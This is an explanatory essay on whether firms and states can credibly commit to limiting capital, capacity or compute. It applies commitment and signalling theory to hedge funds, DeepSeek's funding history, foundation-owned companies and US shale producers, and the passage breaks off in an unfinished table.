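# Deliberate resource restraint by firms and states, and whether it can be a credible commitment

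## What it takes to make a promise of restraint believable

Resource restraint means choosing not to raise capital, expand or acquire capacity when one could. Capacity is the most that a firm or state can produce with the plant, weapons or machines it has. A fund manager may turn away investors' money because a bigger fund is harder to invest well, an oil company may drill less to pay out more cash, and a navy may stop building battleships on condition that other navies stop too. The subject matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers compete largely by buying computing power. The AI slowdown of 2026 made it a practical question whether any of them could promise to buy or use less and have rivals act on the promise.

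Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others believe it because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Restraint is harder to make credible than investment. When a company builds a factory, it spends money it cannot get back, so its rivals can reasonably conclude that it means to produce. Holding off requires no such spending, and the company can change its mind at any time. Outsiders may not even recognize restraint, since an empty building site looks the same whether the owner chose to wait or failed to find a lender.

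### Capital, capacity and use

A firm can hold back when it raises money, when it spends the money on equipment, or when it decides how heavily to use the equipment it has. In AI, that equipment is mostly specialised chips, which supply compute, the computing power used to build and run AI models. The number of chips measures capacity, while the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) measures use. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) measures how much calculation went into a particular job, such as training one model.

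The units can be converted into one another only approximately. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that rate would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Because developers own chips of many makes and ages, analysts often restate a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

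A promise about money is fairly easy to check, at least for a company that publishes accounts, but it has a loophole, because a firm with little capital may still rent machines. A promise about capacity is visible and somewhat slow to break, because data centres are large and take a long time to build. A promise about use is hard to check and very quick to break, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a more capable model in the afternoon with no change outside the building.

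### Binding oneself

Most statements of intent are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking them. Cheap talk works well enough between people who want the same thing, but it works badly between rivals, because a firm that secretly planned to expand would promise restraint in the same words as a firm that meant it.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling also noted that the seller could offer the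 third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the commitment holds only if the third party refuses.

A promise also needs a penalty for breaking it. Schelling observed that corporations can borrow and sign contracts because they have a "right" to be sued, since nobody would deal with a firm that could walk away unpunished. Where no court will enforce the bargain, a party can pledge its reputation instead, but then the promise and the outcome must both be public. If a government agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", no one can tell afterwards whether it did. Schelling's remedy was to write the bargain in terms of something observable, even if that is not what the parties really care about. He also thought a binding threat should leave its maker as little discretion as possible, since any loophole the other side can see weakens it. The same applies to promises of restraint.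 "We will not expand irresponsibly" is a weak promise because it lets whoever makes it decide what counts as irresponsible.

A promise of restraint may not be believable even if it is sincere when made. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan today can stop being the best plan tomorrow, even if the planner's aims never change and the planner understands the situation perfectly. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could achieve this by refusing ever to build levees. Once the houses stand, though, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this and build there, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem because once an invention exists, society gains by withdrawing the protection that encouraged it.

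Under mutual restraint, a firm promises not to build so that its rival will not build either. Once the rival has let its sites and orders lapse, the firm has more to gain from building than before, and a rival with any foresight will realize this before giving anything up. Kydland and Prescott concluded from this kind of problem that policymakers do better under a rule they cannot revise than when they are free to choose the best action each time.

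A monopolist selling durable goods faces a version of this problem. It would like to sell a few units at a high price and then stop. But afterward it gains by selling a few more at a lower price, and buyers who expect the cut will wait for it. The Coase conjecture is that the seller loses its market power as a result. McAfee (2019) lists devices that economists have proposed for committing the seller to restraint, including renting the goods out instead of selling them, offering money-back guarantees, renting the factory so that staying in the market is expensive, and destroying the production facilities. McAfee argues that even a small cost of capacity makes the conjecture fail in one main version of the problem, because selling quickly requires more plant than selling slowly, so a seller with little plant is already partly committed to selling slowly.

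### What the promise costs, and when

A costly signal is an act that would be worthwhile only for someone who means to keep the promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), divides such signals into two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to be punished later, usually by their own public, if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs by paying up front for something like mobilising troops. Real acts often do both. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war, which changes what the state will want to do next. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, but not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

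Restraint does not fit either of Fearon's types very well, because its cost is the profit or power forgone each year the restraint lasts. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, supplies the missing category, installment costs. Quek sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The sender bears sunk costs now and cannot recover them, as when a firm scraps a working plant. The sender bears tied-hands costs later, and only after breaking the promise, as with a contractual penalty for expanding. Installment costs also come later, but the sender bears them even if no one ever issues a challenge, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender bears reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping the promise, as a tenant recovers a deposit.

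Forgone growth is an installment cost, and as Quek notes of many such costs, the sender can stop incurring them. A firm that has held back for three years is not bound to hold back in the fourth. Quek concludes that such signals may need a tied-hands device to support them. In his experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, and low ones did no better than a costless statement. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments tested signals between states, so they are only suggestive for companies, but they favour a reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit, over a grand gesture.

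An older name for the deposit is a "hostage". The economist Oliver Williamson used the word for assets that one party puts at risk so that the other will trade with it. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal and support a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. He noted that both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A hostage can raise the cost of cheating and may compensate the victim, and a party's willingness to hand one over reveals something about that party.

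However, a hostage makes a promise believable only if the giver values it enough to keep the promise and the holder is willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman retells the story of King Stephen of England, who agreed to withdraw his army from John Marshall's position if John handed over his second son, William. John used the respite to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and the means to make more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William, and he could not bring himself to carry out the threat. A penalty clause against an AI developer could likewise fail if the sum were small compared with the gain from expanding, or if the party entitled to the money preferred not to claim it.

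### Why a factory commits its owner

The theory of capacity as commitment grew out of the antitrust question of whether an established firm can deter a newcomer. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that it can, by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, and that this capacity deters entry partly because the firm cannot undo the investment. Some of the capacity may stand idle as long as no one enters. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, emphasized that what the established firm does before entry shapes what the newcomer expects to happen afterwards.

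*Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust* (Holt and Scheffman, 1988) gives an example of a threat that isn't credible. The market price is $10 minus $2 for every unit sold. The incumbent makes each unit for $4 and has already sunk $1.50. A newcomer could make one unit for $4, plus a fixed cost of $1. The incumbent threatens to keep selling 1.5 units even if the newcomer enters, which would push the price down to $5 and leave the newcomer with no profit. But once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent would earn $2 over running costs by selling one unit at $6, and only $1.50 by carrying out its threat. The newcomer can work this out, so it enters.

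Now suppose the incumbent first spends $4, irreversibly, on two units of new capacity that bring its running cost down to $2 a unit. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent earns $4.50 over running costs by selling 1.5 units and $4 by selling one. The investment makes the same threat believable because carrying it out is now more profitable than backing down. The newcomer therefore stays away, and the incumbent's profit after all its fixed costs is $2.50 instead of $0.50.

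Leaving a factory unbuilt does not commit a firm to restraint, because the firm's costs and incentives stay the same. Holt and Scheffman do describe situations in which a firm gains by investing too little. If two firms sell similar products and compete on price, one that cuts its costs will charge less, the other will lower its price in response, and both may end up earning less. A firm can therefore profit by not installing a cheaper process. But in a two-stage model like theirs, the restraint is binding because firms invest first and set prices afterwards, with no chance to invest again. Outside the model, a firm can usually go back and invest.

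A promise not to add capacity is more believable the longer that capacity would take to build. If a plant takes three years to build, a firm that has not started construction cannot gain from breaking its promise within three years. Restraint in capacity therefore includes a small commitment that keeps renewing until construction starts. Destroying a plant, or making it useless for the forbidden purpose, lengthens the delay. Schelling made a similar point when he wrote that two countries wishing to keep an island out of military use might have to ruin it.

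### Judo economics

A firm or state can benefit from limiting its own size. Gelman and Salop (1982), in *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, studied a small firm entering a market that a large one dominates. They called the entrant's strategy judo economics because the small firm uses the large firm's size against it.

Round numbers make the mechanism plain. An incumbent has 100 customers, each paying 100, and no costs. An entrant offers the same product at 80. At equal prices every customer prefers the incumbent, and the incumbent must charge everyone the same price. It can match the offer, keep all its customers and earn 80 × 100 = 8,000. Or it can leave its price alone and let the entrant take K customers, which brings in 100 × (100 − K). Tolerating the entrant is at least as good as matching when

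100 × (100 − K) ≥ 8,000, that is, when K ≤ 20.

An entrant with room for 20 customers survives and takes in 1,600. With room for 30, it sells nothing, because the incumbent would keep only 7,000 by standing aside and so cuts its price. Gelman and Salop stress that exceeding the limit even slightly provokes a full response. The entrant can also choose its price. A deeper discount would cost the incumbent more to match, so the incumbent will tolerate a larger rival. At a price of p, it will accept losing up to 100 − p customers, so an entrant without costs does best at a price of 50, serving 50 people and taking in 2,500.

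The strategy works only if the incumbent believes that the entrant will stick to K. If it suspects that the entrant will serve 20 customers this month and 60 the next, it will match the entrant's price at once. Gelman and Salop acknowledge that the entrant may struggle to convince the incumbent, because a firm can add capacity secretly or buy extra output from subcontractors. (A developer that owns few chips but can rent more is in the same position.) They suggest that the entrant might be more persuasive if it designed a product with limited appeal, since widening the appeal later would take new tooling, a new advertising campaign or some other outlay that it could not recover.

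The entrant holds back because restraint is profitable, and the incumbent can see this. If the incumbent left the market, the entrant would no longer have a reason to stay small.

### Whether anyone is looking

All of this assumes that the other side sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even slight error. Suppose a rival is certain that a firm has held back, then receives a report that the firm has expanded. Because such reports are occasionally wrong, the rival dismisses this one as an error. The firm can therefore expand without changing the rival's behavior, so the rival's certainty was misplaced.

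Bagwell's prediction should probably not be taken literally. If it were, it would make nearly every promise of restraint ineffective, since no one observes anything perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends crucially on considering only equilibria in which no player randomises. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, varied the quality of the second player's information and found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

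Paying for inspection looks like a more troublesome problem in practice. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, a small cost of inspection can undo a commitment as thoroughly as if inspection were impossible. A rival who expects the promise to be kept has no reason to pay for an inspection, and a promiser who expects no inspection has less reason to keep the promise. This is a reason to settle verification (checking by someone other than the promiser) in advance and pay for it routinely, so that nobody has to decide each year whether it is worth the money.

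### When mutual restraint lasts

Rivals who meet repeatedly can also hold each other to a limit if each restrains itself only as long as the other does. They must be more patient if cheating would take longer to notice.

In a model with two rivals, each earns 3 per period while both hold back and 1 per period while they compete openly. If one expands while the other still holds back, the one that expands earns 5 and the other earns less than 1. Each side holds back until it discovers a breach, then competes permanently. The detection lag, k, is the number of periods in which a cheater earns 5 before the other side responds. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 received one period from now, and it lies between 0 and 1.

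Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, or [5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is the better choice when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a cheater gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is how much the cheater's payoff falls when cheating gives way to open rivalry. With a lag of one period, a rival must value the next period at least half as much as the current one for restraint to hold. A longer lag requires far more patience, as the middle column below shows.

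| Detection lag (periods) | Lowest d that sustains restraint | Lowest d if the cheater keeps a lead worth 2 per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column relaxes the generous assumption that discovery wipes out whatever the cheater gained. If the head start leaves the cheater with 2 per period instead of 1, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. If it leaves the cheater with 3 or more per period, no degree of patience is enough to sustain restraint. This is the arithmetic behind the fear of breakout, in which one party abandons a limit to gain a lead before others can respond.

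The discount factor, d, also reflects how likely the contest is to continue. Suppose a firm values next quarter at 0.98 of this one but sees a 20 per cent chance each quarter that the contest will end before the next begins. Its effective d is 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.78, and in the basic game it will keep to the limit only if rivals would respond within two quarters. This alone makes people who believe a race is nearly won unreliable partners in restraint, however honest they are.

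Long construction times do not necessarily shorten a cheater's head start. If the cheater and its rival each need three years to build, the head start is as long as the rival took to notice. Slow construction helps if it makes the cheating visible early, or if the rival has a faster response than building.

Schelling advised dividing a large bargain into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both hesitate to go first, but they can alternate small gifts so that neither ever risks more than one small gift. In the game above, if smaller steps cut the cheater's payoff from 5 to 4, the threshold falls from one half to one third. At a lag of four periods, the required d falls from 0.84 to 0.76.

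Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint. Open rivalry also sustains itself, since a party that expects the other to expand does best to expand as well, so restraint may never begin. Small breaches can also go unpunished even when they are discovered. Gelman and Salop, writing about cartels whose members secretly undercut the agreed price, noted that the others may prefer tolerating a little cheating to punishing it with a price cut across the whole market. A cheater who understands this will keep each breach too small to be worth punishing.

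### Six questions to put to a case

Payoffs are seldom known in actual cases, but the same questions apply to each. What did the firm or state give up, and could it actually have obtained it? What losses did holding back cause, and did they occur once or every year? Who besides the promiser could check whether the promise was kept, and how soon would they have known of a breach? How quickly could the promiser have reversed course, and what would it have lost by doing so? What pressure did it face, whether from rivals, investors, voters or a rising price, and did the restraint hold?

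## Investment funds and companies that turn away capital

Some fund managers give up little by refusing money, because a fund can grow too big to invest it well. Company founders who turn investors away usually want to keep control, and a few have gone further by putting their shares under a charter that their successors cannot easily change.

### Funds that close to new investors

A fund beats the market by finding securities that other investors have mispriced. These are limited in supply, and a large buyer drives up their price while still buying, so returns fall as a fund grows. Berk and Green (2004) built a model of the fund industry on this assumption in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In the model, investors send money to funds that have done well. The new money lowers those funds' returns, and it stops arriving only when investors no longer expect the fund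 to beat an index after fees. A very skilled manager therefore ends up running a very large fund with ordinary returns, and is rewarded for that skill by collecting fees on a larger sum.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a manager might close a fund to new money early. Suppose the manager could beat the index by 10 percentage points a year with a tiny fund, but loses one point of that advantage for every $1 billion in the fund. With q billion dollars, the yearly gain over the index is q × (10 − q) per cent of $1 billion, which peaks at $250 million when q is 5. If the manager charges a 2 per cent fee and accepts everyone, investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $8 billion, where the remaining advantage just covers the fee.

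| Arrangement | Fund size | Yearly gain over the index, before fees | Manager's fees | Left for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 2% fee | $8bn | $160m | $160m | $0 |
| Closed, 2% fee | $5bn | $250m | $100m | $150m |
| Closed, 5% fee | $5bn | $250m | $250m | $0 |

If the fee stays the same, closing the fund to new money costs the manager $60 million a year and benefits existing investors. With the higher fee, the manager gains $90 million by keeping the fund small, and investors do no better than they would in an index fund. A manager rich enough to supply all of the fund's capital could keep the whole $250 million.

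Renaissance Technologies, Jim Simons's firm, followed much the same sequence with its Medallion fund. Medallion began trading in 1988 and closed to new investors in 1993. It originally charged 5 per cent of assets and 20 per cent of profits, and Renaissance raised the share of profits to 36 per cent in 2001 and 44 per cent in 2002. The firm then returned the remaining outsiders' money, and by the end of 2005 it was running Medallion almost entirely for its own staff. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Zuckerman (2019) put the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after them.

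Renaissance held Medallion at around $10 billion in its later years by regularly paying out profits as well as shutting out new investors. Without the payouts, $10 billion growing at 40 per cent a year would become about $289 billion in ten years. Nothing obliges the firm to keep paying out profits or excluding outsiders. Medallion has stayed closed for three decades because opening it would cost its owners money.

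Renaissance as a whole still sought outside capital. In 2005 it opened a separate fund for outsiders, which traded more slowly than Medallion and which the firm believed could absorb as much as $100 billion. The two funds have sometimes performed very differently. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76 per cent, while the outsiders' fund lost roughly a fifth.

Ordinary mutual funds are a harder test, because their managers earn most of their income from fees based on the assets they manage for others. Closing a fund to new investment should limit those fees, so it might be a costly signal that managers put returns first. *Good Stewards, Cheap Talkers, or Family Men?* (Bris, Gulen and colleagues, 2007) examined 125 American equity funds that closed to new investment between 1993 and 2004. The title refers to competing explanations for why managers close funds: to protect existing investors, to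 advertise, or to steer customers towards the company's other funds.

The funds in the sample closed after superior performance and unusually large inflows, as the good-steward account predicts. But their managers raised fees when they closed, to make up for the income they lost by limiting the fund's size. When a fund later shrank, the manager reopened it, and the reopened funds did not earn superior returns. *Good Stewards, Cheap Talkers, or Family Men?* concludes that a closure does not help investors identify better managers. The fee increase largely explains why, since existing investors were reimbursing managers for the cost of using closure as a signal.

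Closed funds can also keep taking in money. Fidelity closed its Magellan fund to most new investors in 1997, but existing holders, including many savers in workplace pension plans, could still add money. Helped by a rising stock market, the fund grew to more than $100 billion by 2000. Fidelity reopened it in January 2008, after it had shrunk to less than half that size. Announcing a closure can itself bring in money, since investors may hurry to buy before the deadline, so some funds give very short notice.

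Size may not harm returns as much as managers suggest. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compared funds with almost identical records that fell on either side of a boundary in the star ratings given by the research firm Morningstar. Funds with the extra star attracted more money, but there was little evidence that this money reduced their later returns. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model incorrectly handles departures from a fund's best size. Neither result rules out a hard limit for a fund like Medallion, which trades quickly on small mispricings, but both are reasons for outsiders not to simply accept a mutual fund manager's statement that the fund has become too big.

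A fund that closes to new investors probably helps its competitors and gives them no reason to do the same, whereas a promise of mutual restraint is meant to make them hold back too. Some financial economists think that a fund's returns fall as the whole industry grows, as well as when the fund itself grows. If so, a fund that closes alone leaves more mispriced securities for other funds to buy, and the investors it turns away become their customers.

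### DeepSeek's three years without outside investors

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, took no outside investment from its founding in 2023 until the spring of 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had started in 2015. High-Flyer had grown to about 100 billion yuan by 2021, and in 2023 Liang said it was no longer raising much money from the public.

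Liang may not have had much capital to refuse at the start. He told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that he was talking to possible funders, but that many venture capitalists wanted a way to cash out and products they could sell soon, so a laboratory that put research first would find it hard to raise money from them. In July 2024 he told Yu that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He also said that more investment did not necessarily produce more innovation, or the big firms would already have monopolised it.

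DeepSeek began actually refusing investment in 2025, after its R1 model had made it famous. Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence* reported that Liang owned 84 per cent of the company and people connected to High-Flyer owned the rest. Liang did not want an investor with a large stake who could press for quicker profits.

Liang did, however, invest heavily in computing power. High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 chips in 2019 and a further 1 billion yuan on one with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, the year before Washington restricted their export. Asked whether he had been deliberately building a reserve, Liang told Yu that researchers always want more computing power and that the company set out to deploy as much of it as possible. Because DeepSeek had a hedge fund's wealth and a stock of chips that few Chinese companies could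 match, a rival would have been badly mistaken to take its lack of outside investors as a sign of modest ambitions.

Export controls also reduced what DeepSeek gave up by refusing outside capital. While a Chinese laboratory could not legally buy the best chips, another few billion yuan would not have bought it proportionately more compute. Money became more useful to Liang than it had been in 2024 as Huawei began selling Chinese-made alternatives. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked onto the Chinese internet. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang described Huawei's newest system as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies received,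 according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Outsiders had very little idea how many chips the company held. In late 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. According to the leaked minutes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips in mid-2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported them, and Liang's remark about noncompliant chips suggests why the company might not want an accurate count made public. If the lower figure is right, a well-informed analyst had overestimated DeepSeek's capacity several times over. An analyst could just as easily underestimate the capacity of a company that had promised not to expand.

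DeepSeek stopped refusing outside capital when competing became more expensive. The Information reported in June 2026 that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* pointed instead to Chinese competitors, including ByteDance and the well-funded startups Moonshot and Z.ai. Both may have contributed. The round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. The largest outside contributions were 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. Sinocism (2026) published a translated Chinese commentary saying the deal broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". But in the 2024 interview he had ruled out financing only in the short term, which left him free to raise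 money later.

By Liang's account, the years of self-funding had held DeepSeek back. In a transcript of the investor meeting that Momentum Works translated, he said that DeepSeek had too little capital for enough high-quality data labelling, and that half of its core researchers were now labelling data. According to the minutes that Zhang saw, the company was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, had about a twentieth of their computing power, and could not afford to train a model as large as the largest ones even if it spent the entire round on compute. Liang was addressing people he hoped would invest, so he had a motive to stress what money could buy. But he also said in the same meeting that the bottleneck in data labelling was time, and had little to do with capital.

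A second round followed. Liang was reportedly so angry after the leak that he paused it and put off plans for a stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reported during the pause that the company was seeking more money for an ambitious expansion, including more computing capacity. The round later went ahead and, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, raised nearly $16 billion from Chinese technology companies, venture investors and powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, published on 20 November, identified the new investors from updated company registration records and reported that the target rose from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion and finally to about 105.5 billion. Because the round went ahead within four months, the July pause should not be interpreted as a decision to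 slow down.

Liang benefited greatly as an owner from waiting to sell stakes. Outside investors paid roughly 30 billion yuan for about 7 per cent of the company in the first round, at a valuation of 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Investors in the second round received 17.3 per cent. Together the two groups would hold a little under a quarter of the company. ChinaTalk estimated in August that Liang was already richer than the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. If he had sold the same stakes in 2023, he would have received a tiny fraction of the money.

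DeepSeek's rivals reacted to its low prices, not to its refusal of capital. When it released a very cheap model in May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its flagship to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. The judo strategy that Gelman and Salop described did not protect DeepSeek, perhaps because of its open-source policy. Other companies could download the model and run it on their own machines, so DeepSeek's small size did not limit how many customers the incumbents could lose.

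DeepSeek's abstention did not slow investment either. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, noted that by June 2026 the AI developer Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and its competitor MiniMax had also listed its shares. That month, Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, described a funding boom in which DeepSeek's own round set the record. Tencent, which had cut its prices in response to DeepSeek two years earlier, was by then DeepSeek's largest outside shareholder.

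### Companies under the control of a foundation

Liang could reverse his policy because he owned the company. A founder who wants the policy to last can create a foundation-owned company by irrevocably transferring the shares to a foundation, a legal entity that has assets and a board but no owners. The foundation's charter sets out its purposes, which typically include looking after the company and giving to charity, and often requires the foundation to keep control of the company. Board members cannot sell the foundation or keep the proceeds of selling the company for themselves.

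A charter of this kind limits outside capital indirectly, by limiting how many votes the company can sell. Suppose a foundation holds 60 of a company's 100 shares and must keep at least half the votes. If it buys no more shares, the company can issue only 20 new ones, because 60 is half of 120. The limit is much looser if the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, because the foundation then keeps half the votes with one eleventh of the capital.

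A founder who has given shares to a foundation cannot simply take them back, and the foundation's board usually cannot rewrite the charter by itself. In Denmark, where many of the largest companies have foundation owners, the board needs the consent of a public authority. In Germany a state authority must approve the change, and since 2023 the civil code has allowed a foundation to change its basic purpose only under narrow conditions, for example when it can no longer fulfil the old one. The process is slow and leaves a public record, so a rival would normally have some warning before a restriction in the charter was removed.

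Germany's best-known example is the Carl Zeiss Foundation. Ernst Abbe, a physicist and co-owner of the Zeiss optical works, established it in 1889 and soon gave it his shares. It now owns all of Carl Zeiss AG and of the glassmaker Schott AG, and its statute forbids it to sell shares in either. The foundation operated both businesses directly until 2004, when a reform turned them into joint-stock companies but kept the ban on selling. The ban does not stop their subsidiaries from raising equity, and outside investors can buy shares in Carl Zeiss Meditec, the medical technology subsidiary, and in Schott Pharma, which Schott listed in 2023.

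Bosch, the German engineering company, relies less on foundation law. Its charitable owner, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, is legally a limited company, so its shareholders can amend its articles. The protection comes from separating capital from voting rights. The Stiftung holds about 94 per cent of Bosch's capital but has no voting rights, while a separate industrial trust holds about 93 per cent of the votes and almost none of the capital. The trustees could vote to sell Bosch, but they would gain almost nothing because most of the proceeds would go to the Stiftung.

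The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is listed on the stock market but controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the capital and 77 per cent of the votes through a holding company. The foundation's articles forbid it to dispose of the shares that carry extra votes. In 2025 the foundation used its voting power to replace much of Novo Nordisk's board, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company.

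None of these charters limits how much the company may build. When demand for Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drugs exceeded what it could make, its capital spending rose from about 26 billion kroner in 2023 to 47 billion in 2024. The foundation's holding company also bought the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and passed three of its factories on to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Bosch agreed in 2024 to pay about $8 billion for a heating and air-conditioning business. Both could draw on profits and borrow. (OpenAI's early limit on investors' returns had a similar gap, since it restricted what each investor could earn and not how much the company could raise.)

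Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied since the 1990s whether foundation ownership makes companies more cautious. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies carried less debt than others and replaced their managers less often. They also survived much longer, with about 60 per cent reaching the age of 40, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies. The caution does not seem to have hurt their performance much. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse than the rest, and an earlier comparison of large Danish companies (Thomsen, 1996) found no clear penalty in profitability or growth.

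The charter alone does not explain the whole difference in survival. Founders do not choose at random which companies to give to a foundation. They tend to give late in life, when the business is already profitable and can finance itself. A company given to a foundation at the age of 30 has already survived the years in which most companies fail. Researchers can compare firms of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot see what the founder knew about the firm's prospects. Low debt may also reflect the founder's choice, because a founder whose company needed a lot of outside money would be less likely to choose this form of ownership. Foundation control also prevents most takeovers. If a study counts acquired companies as not surviving, foundation-owned companies will appear to last longer partly because their charters forbid a sale, whether or not their businesses are sounder.

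The founder gives up a fortune, which makes the transfer a sunk cost in Quek's sense and strong evidence of sincerity. But it proves only that the founder wants to keep the company independent. Competitors have no reason to expect the company to produce less. Novo Nordisk's main rival, Eli Lilly, which sells competing weight-loss drugs, did not act as if it expected Novo Nordisk to do so. Eli Lilly said in February 2025 that its investment in American factories since 2020 would exceed $50 billion.

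## Capital discipline among US shale oil producers

"Capital discipline" is oil companies' term for holding investment down and returning cash to shareholders. From about 2020, most large US shale oil producers promised it. Shale oil lies in dense rock, which producers drill through sideways and crack with water and sand to release the oil.

A promise to limit drilling is hard for shale producers to keep. A producer can bring a new well into production within months of deciding to drill, so it can break the promise far sooner than a company that has to build a factory first. A well's output also falls by more than half in its first year, so the producer has to decide each year how much to drill. There are also hundreds of producers, most of them too small to move the world price.

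A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation to expand is. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, a new barrel costs $60 to produce, the world uses 100 million barrels a day, and each extra 1 per cent of supply lowers the price by 10 per cent. A company that raises its output from 100,000 to 110,000 barrels a day earns about $100,000 a day on the new barrels and loses $7,000 a day on the old ones, because the price falls by 7 cents. But if all shale producers, who together pump about 9 million barrels a day, grow by 10 per cent, the price falls by $6.30. They then earn about $3 million a day on the new barrels and lose about $57 million a day on the old ones. Each company gains by expanding, whatever the others do, but they are all much worse off if they all expand.

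### From growth to payouts

In the early 2010s producers spent far more than they earned. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, onshore oil companies' cash from operations in 2012 and early 2013 covered only about half of their investment. They had to borrow, issue shares or sell property to cover the rest. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that over the previous decade the shale industry had spent $300 billion more than it took in and written off more than $450 billion of invested capital. More than 190 companies had gone bankrupt.

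When demand for oil collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, the shale producers that survived changed what they offered investors. Pioneer Natural Resources and Devon Energy, two of the larger ones, said they would limit output growth to about 5 per cent a year and pay out much of their spare cash. According to RBN Energy, a consultancy, producers won investors back by turning from "high-risk to high-yield vehicles".

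Analysts measure discipline by the reinvestment rate, which is capital spending divided by cash from operations. The research firm Rystad Energy noted in *US shale reinvestment rates hit three-year high amid inflation* that the rate had often exceeded 100 per cent in earlier years. By the third quarter of 2021 it had dropped to 46 per cent. Payouts to shareholders rose correspondingly. EIA's *This Week in Petroleum* (2023) shows that listed producers paid shareholders $18.9 billion, or 54 per cent of their operating cash, in the last quarter of 2022. The oil producer EOG (2026) reported paying out all $4.7 billion of its free cash flow (the cash left after investment) for 2025.

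| Period | Share of operating cash reinvested | Measured for |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to early 2013 | about 200% | Onshore oil companies (EIA) |
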